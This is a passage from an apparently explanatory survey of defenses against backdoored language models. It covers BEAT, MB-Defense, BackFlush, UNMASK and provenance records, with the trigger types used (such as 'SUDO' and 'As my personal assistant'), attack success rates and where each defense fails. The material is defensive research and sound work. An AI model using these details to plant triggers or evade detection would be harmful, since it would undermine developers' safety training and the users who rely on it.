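*Probe Before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) addresses backdoors that disable a model's safety training, so that a trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The paper's defense, BEAT, checks inputs by looking for missing refusals, because refusals are much more alike than harmful answers are.

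The defender first chooses a probe, a harmful request that the model consistently refuses. To check a user's input, BEAT adds it after the probe and sends both to the model. If the input is ordinary, the model still refuses. If it contains the trigger, the model's safety training stops working for the probe too, and the model refuses much less often.

BEAT needs only the model's text output, so it can work with a model behind a commercial interface. It samples ten responses to the probe alone and ten to the probe combined with the input, keeping only the first ten tokens of each because refusals usually come at the start. A small language model turns the responses into vectors. BEAT then pairs each response in one set with a response in the other so that the total difference is as small as possible, and uses the average difference between pairs as the score. If all 20 responses are similar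 refusals, the score is close to zero. If the model refuses the probe alone ten times but the combined prompt only twice, eight pairs match a refusal with something else, and the score is high.

The main tests covered Llama-3.1, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5, plus five backdoored models that other researchers had built from Llama-2. With the threshold set to flag 5% of untriggered inputs, BEAT caught every triggered input in every test, while ONION caught 46–62% on average. In a more realistic test, with its threshold set using 100 harmless prompts, BEAT caught 99–100% of triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 5–8% of others.

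Nearly all of these triggers were odd words or fixed phrases, such as "SUDO", some invented Latin and several run-together words. One was a passage of Shakespeare, which is fluent but was the same every time. Yi and colleagues also tested one sentence structure as a trigger. BEAT scored a randomly chosen triggered input higher than a randomly chosen untriggered one 93.7% of the time, or 96.5% when it averaged the results from three probes. ONION did so 75.8% of the time. This result is encouraging, but it covers one structure and one model, and the researchers did not test style triggers.

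BEAT is designed only for backdoors that disable refusals, so there is no reason to expect it to detect one that inserts bad code into an otherwise acceptable answer. It also requires extra computation for every input, though generating ten short responses together took only 0.67 seconds on Llama-3.1.

### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, try to remove the backdoor itself, whereas input checks have to catch each trigger as it arrives. Their method, MB-Defense, acts during training and then repairs the trained model. It doesn't need to identify the poisoned examples or the attacker's trigger.

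The developer first adds some poison of their own, which the paper calls defensive poisoning. In the experiments, this meant four meaningless triggers, each paired with a string of random words as the response. Each pair replaced 1% of the training data. After normal training, the developer trains the model a little more on 128 clean examples, with and without the defensive triggers, to minimize

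loss = CE(x, y) − λ log σ(π(y | x_d) / π(y_d | x_d))

Here x is an ordinary instruction and y is its correct answer. The cross-entropy term, CE, is low when the model gives that answer a high probability. The instruction x_d is x with a defensive trigger, y_d is the random-word response, and π is the probability the model gives a response. The function σ converts the ratio to a number below 1. The second term rewards the model for giving the correct answer a higher probability than the random-word response when a defensive trigger is present. This term has a weight λ of 0.1.

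If the model learns the attacker's trigger and the defensive triggers in much the same way, training it to ignore the defensive triggers should also make it ignore the attacker's.

Kim and Lee tested this on four language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, after poisoning 20% of a 52,000-instruction dataset. The planted behavior was either abusive replies or refusals to answer. The table shows the attack success rate for abusive replies from Llama-2. The style trigger was the way GPT-4o rewrites an instruction.

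| Trigger | No defense | ONION | Further training on clean examples only | MB-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 84% | 29% | 80% | 1% |
| Inserted sentence | 96% | 81% | 91% | 1% |
| Sentence structure | 96% | 87% | 95% | 0% |
| Style | 84% | 54% | 2% | 0% |

MB-Defense also worked when the trigger was the natural phrase "As my personal assistant" at the start of a request, reducing abusive replies from 84% to 0% and refusals from 89% to 1%. These are among the best published results for fluent triggers, but the style backdoor in the table was so fragile that 128 clean examples nearly removed it.

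The repair can reduce the model's accuracy on ordinary instructions. For the attacks with abusive replies, Qwen3-8B answered 77–81% correctly after MB-Defense, compared with 90% for a version trained on clean data. Part of this loss came from the attack, since the poisoned models scored 78–85% before the repair.

The evidence for the explanation is mixed. After defensive poisoning, the researchers measured how much of a defensive trigger's effect on the model's last layer lay in the main directions of the attacker's trigger. For a sentence structure paired with refusals, the overlap was 39%, compared with 14% for a harmless paraphrase. For a rare word paired with abusive replies, the overlap was 43%, but another meaningless string that nobody had used as a trigger produced 47%. The defensive trigger and the attacker's trigger may well share a mechanism in the first case, but the second result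 doesn't show that they do.

A bigger concern is how sensitive the method is to the number of defensive triggers. On Qwen3-1.7B, every attack succeeded at most 0.5% of the time with four defensive triggers, but between 39% and 97% of the time with six. The rare-word attack succeeded 79% of the time with six, compared with 7% with no defense. Kim and Lee suggest that too many triggers teach the model to respond specially to anything unusual. A developer who doesn't know the attacker's trigger would have trouble noticing that the defense had failed. The paper also leaves open what happens if several attackers poison the same model.

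Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, use a related idea to detect and repair backdoored models after training. They report that a model that already has one backdoor learns another more easily. The defender gives the suspect model and a clean model examples with made-up triggers and compares their losses before any training on those examples. If the suspect model's loss is lower by more than a set threshold, it probably has a backdoor. With a threshold of 1, for instance, the defender would flag a suspect model with a loss of 4.5 if the clean model's loss was 6.

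This test doesn't search for the trigger, so it takes the same time however many words the attacker could have chosen. But it needs a comparable clean model, which someone who has downloaded an unfamiliar model may not have. The paper itself lists reliance on clean models as a weakness of earlier defenses.

To repair the model, the defender trains it on additional clean data and then makes it unlearn those data. The researchers found that this also removes existing backdoors. Their first version unlearned the data by increasing the model's error on them, which removed the backdoors but damaged the model's watermark, a hidden signature that proves who owns it. The final version unlearns more gently by rotating the model's embeddings (its numerical representations of tokens).

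Rachapudi and colleagues report an attack success rate of about 1% after the repair, with clean accuracy of about 99%. The triggers they list are typos, repeated words, unusual patterns and phrases. Some phrases are fluent, but none of the listed triggers is a sentence structure or a style, so these results are weaker evidence about natural-looking triggers than the MB-Defense results.

### Masking one word at a time

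Most language models write from left to right. A masked diffusion language model starts with an answer made entirely of blanks and fills in many positions at once. It can also fill in a blank anywhere in the user's prompt. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses these abilities in a defense called UNMASK, which checks inputs and repairs the model.

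UNMASK gives each token in the prompt two scores. Influence measures how much the model's predicted answer changes when a blank replaces the token. Independence measures how poorly the rest of the prompt explains the token:

independence = m / (m + c)

Here c is the probability the model assigns to the token given the rest of the prompt, and m is the probability it assigns when the whole prompt is blank. UNMASK multiplies the two scores and flags the prompt if any token's product exceeds a threshold set on clean prompts. The table uses invented numbers for a request to sort a list, where the trigger is the word "Please".

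| Token | m | c | Independence | Influence | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 |
| list | 0.001 | 0.199 | 0.005 | 6 | 0.03 |
| A typo | 0.00009 | 0.00001 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

Only the trigger both strongly influences the answer and doesn't fit the request. The word "list" also has a strong influence, but it fits the request, while the typo doesn't fit but hardly affects the answer.

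Independence is close to what a perplexity filter measures, so UNMASK still relies partly on fluency. Its influence score keeps it from flagging every unusual word.

In 40 settings covering two attacks and four models, UNMASK caught an average of 99.3% of triggered inputs while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones. The best of seven older defenses adapted for comparison caught 54.8%. UNMASK also identified the trigger's position more than 99% of the time. The repair step trained the model to respond to prompts containing the trigger as it did to the same prompts without it. With 512 clean prompts, this reduced the average attack success rate from 95% to 1%.

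Some of the triggers were ordinary words, such as "Please". But a single word is easier to isolate than a sentence structure or a style. When a trigger is spread over a whole sentence, masking one token may not change the answer much, so the results on single-word triggers may not carry over.

UNMASK also needs full access to the model, and most language models can't fill in arbitrary blanks as it requires. Both attacks in the study tampered with the training procedure, which a data filter can't inspect, so a developer has good reason to add an input check or a repair method.

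### Recording where data came from

A developer can also record each training example's provenance, which includes the website or contributor it came from, when it was collected and how it was changed afterward. These records don't clean the data by themselves, but they help the developer decide what to exclude before training and what to remove once a problem appears. They work equally well for fluent and meaningless triggers.

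They are especially useful after another defense has found a trigger. Suppose UNMASK identifies a suspicious word and the developer finds it in 40 training examples, all from the same contributor. The developer can then remove everything that contributor supplied, including poisoned examples that don't contain the word.

Removing a whole source could discard much less clean data than an outlier filter. If all 250 poisoned documents in a large corpus came from one source of 10,000 documents, removing that source would discard 39 clean documents for each poisoned one. The filter considered earlier, which discards 5% of the whole corpus, would remove far more clean documents.

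Developers can also detect tampering by storing a cryptographic hash of each file when they collect it. A hash is a short code computed from the file's contents, so if a newly computed hash doesn't match the stored one, the file has changed since collection. A match doesn't show that the file was clean when it was collected.

The main limitation is that a reputable source can contain text from strangers. Graf and colleagues' simulated poison consisted of comments on genuine web pages, so a record listing only the website would have made it look trustworthy. Recording the author of each comment would be more useful, but web archives often lack that information, and an account name may not identify a real person. Excluding all text by unknown authors would remove a lot of ordinary writing, much of it by people with no institutional affiliation.

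Records also become less useful as more people process the data, because the link to the original source is easily lost when one dataset combines several others or a language model rewrites the text. Many developers never see the training data. As Rachapudi and colleagues point out, an attacker can download a clean model from a public hosting site, insert a backdoor and upload it again. A developer who downloads that version needs to know who modified the model and how, but usually has only the uploader's account.
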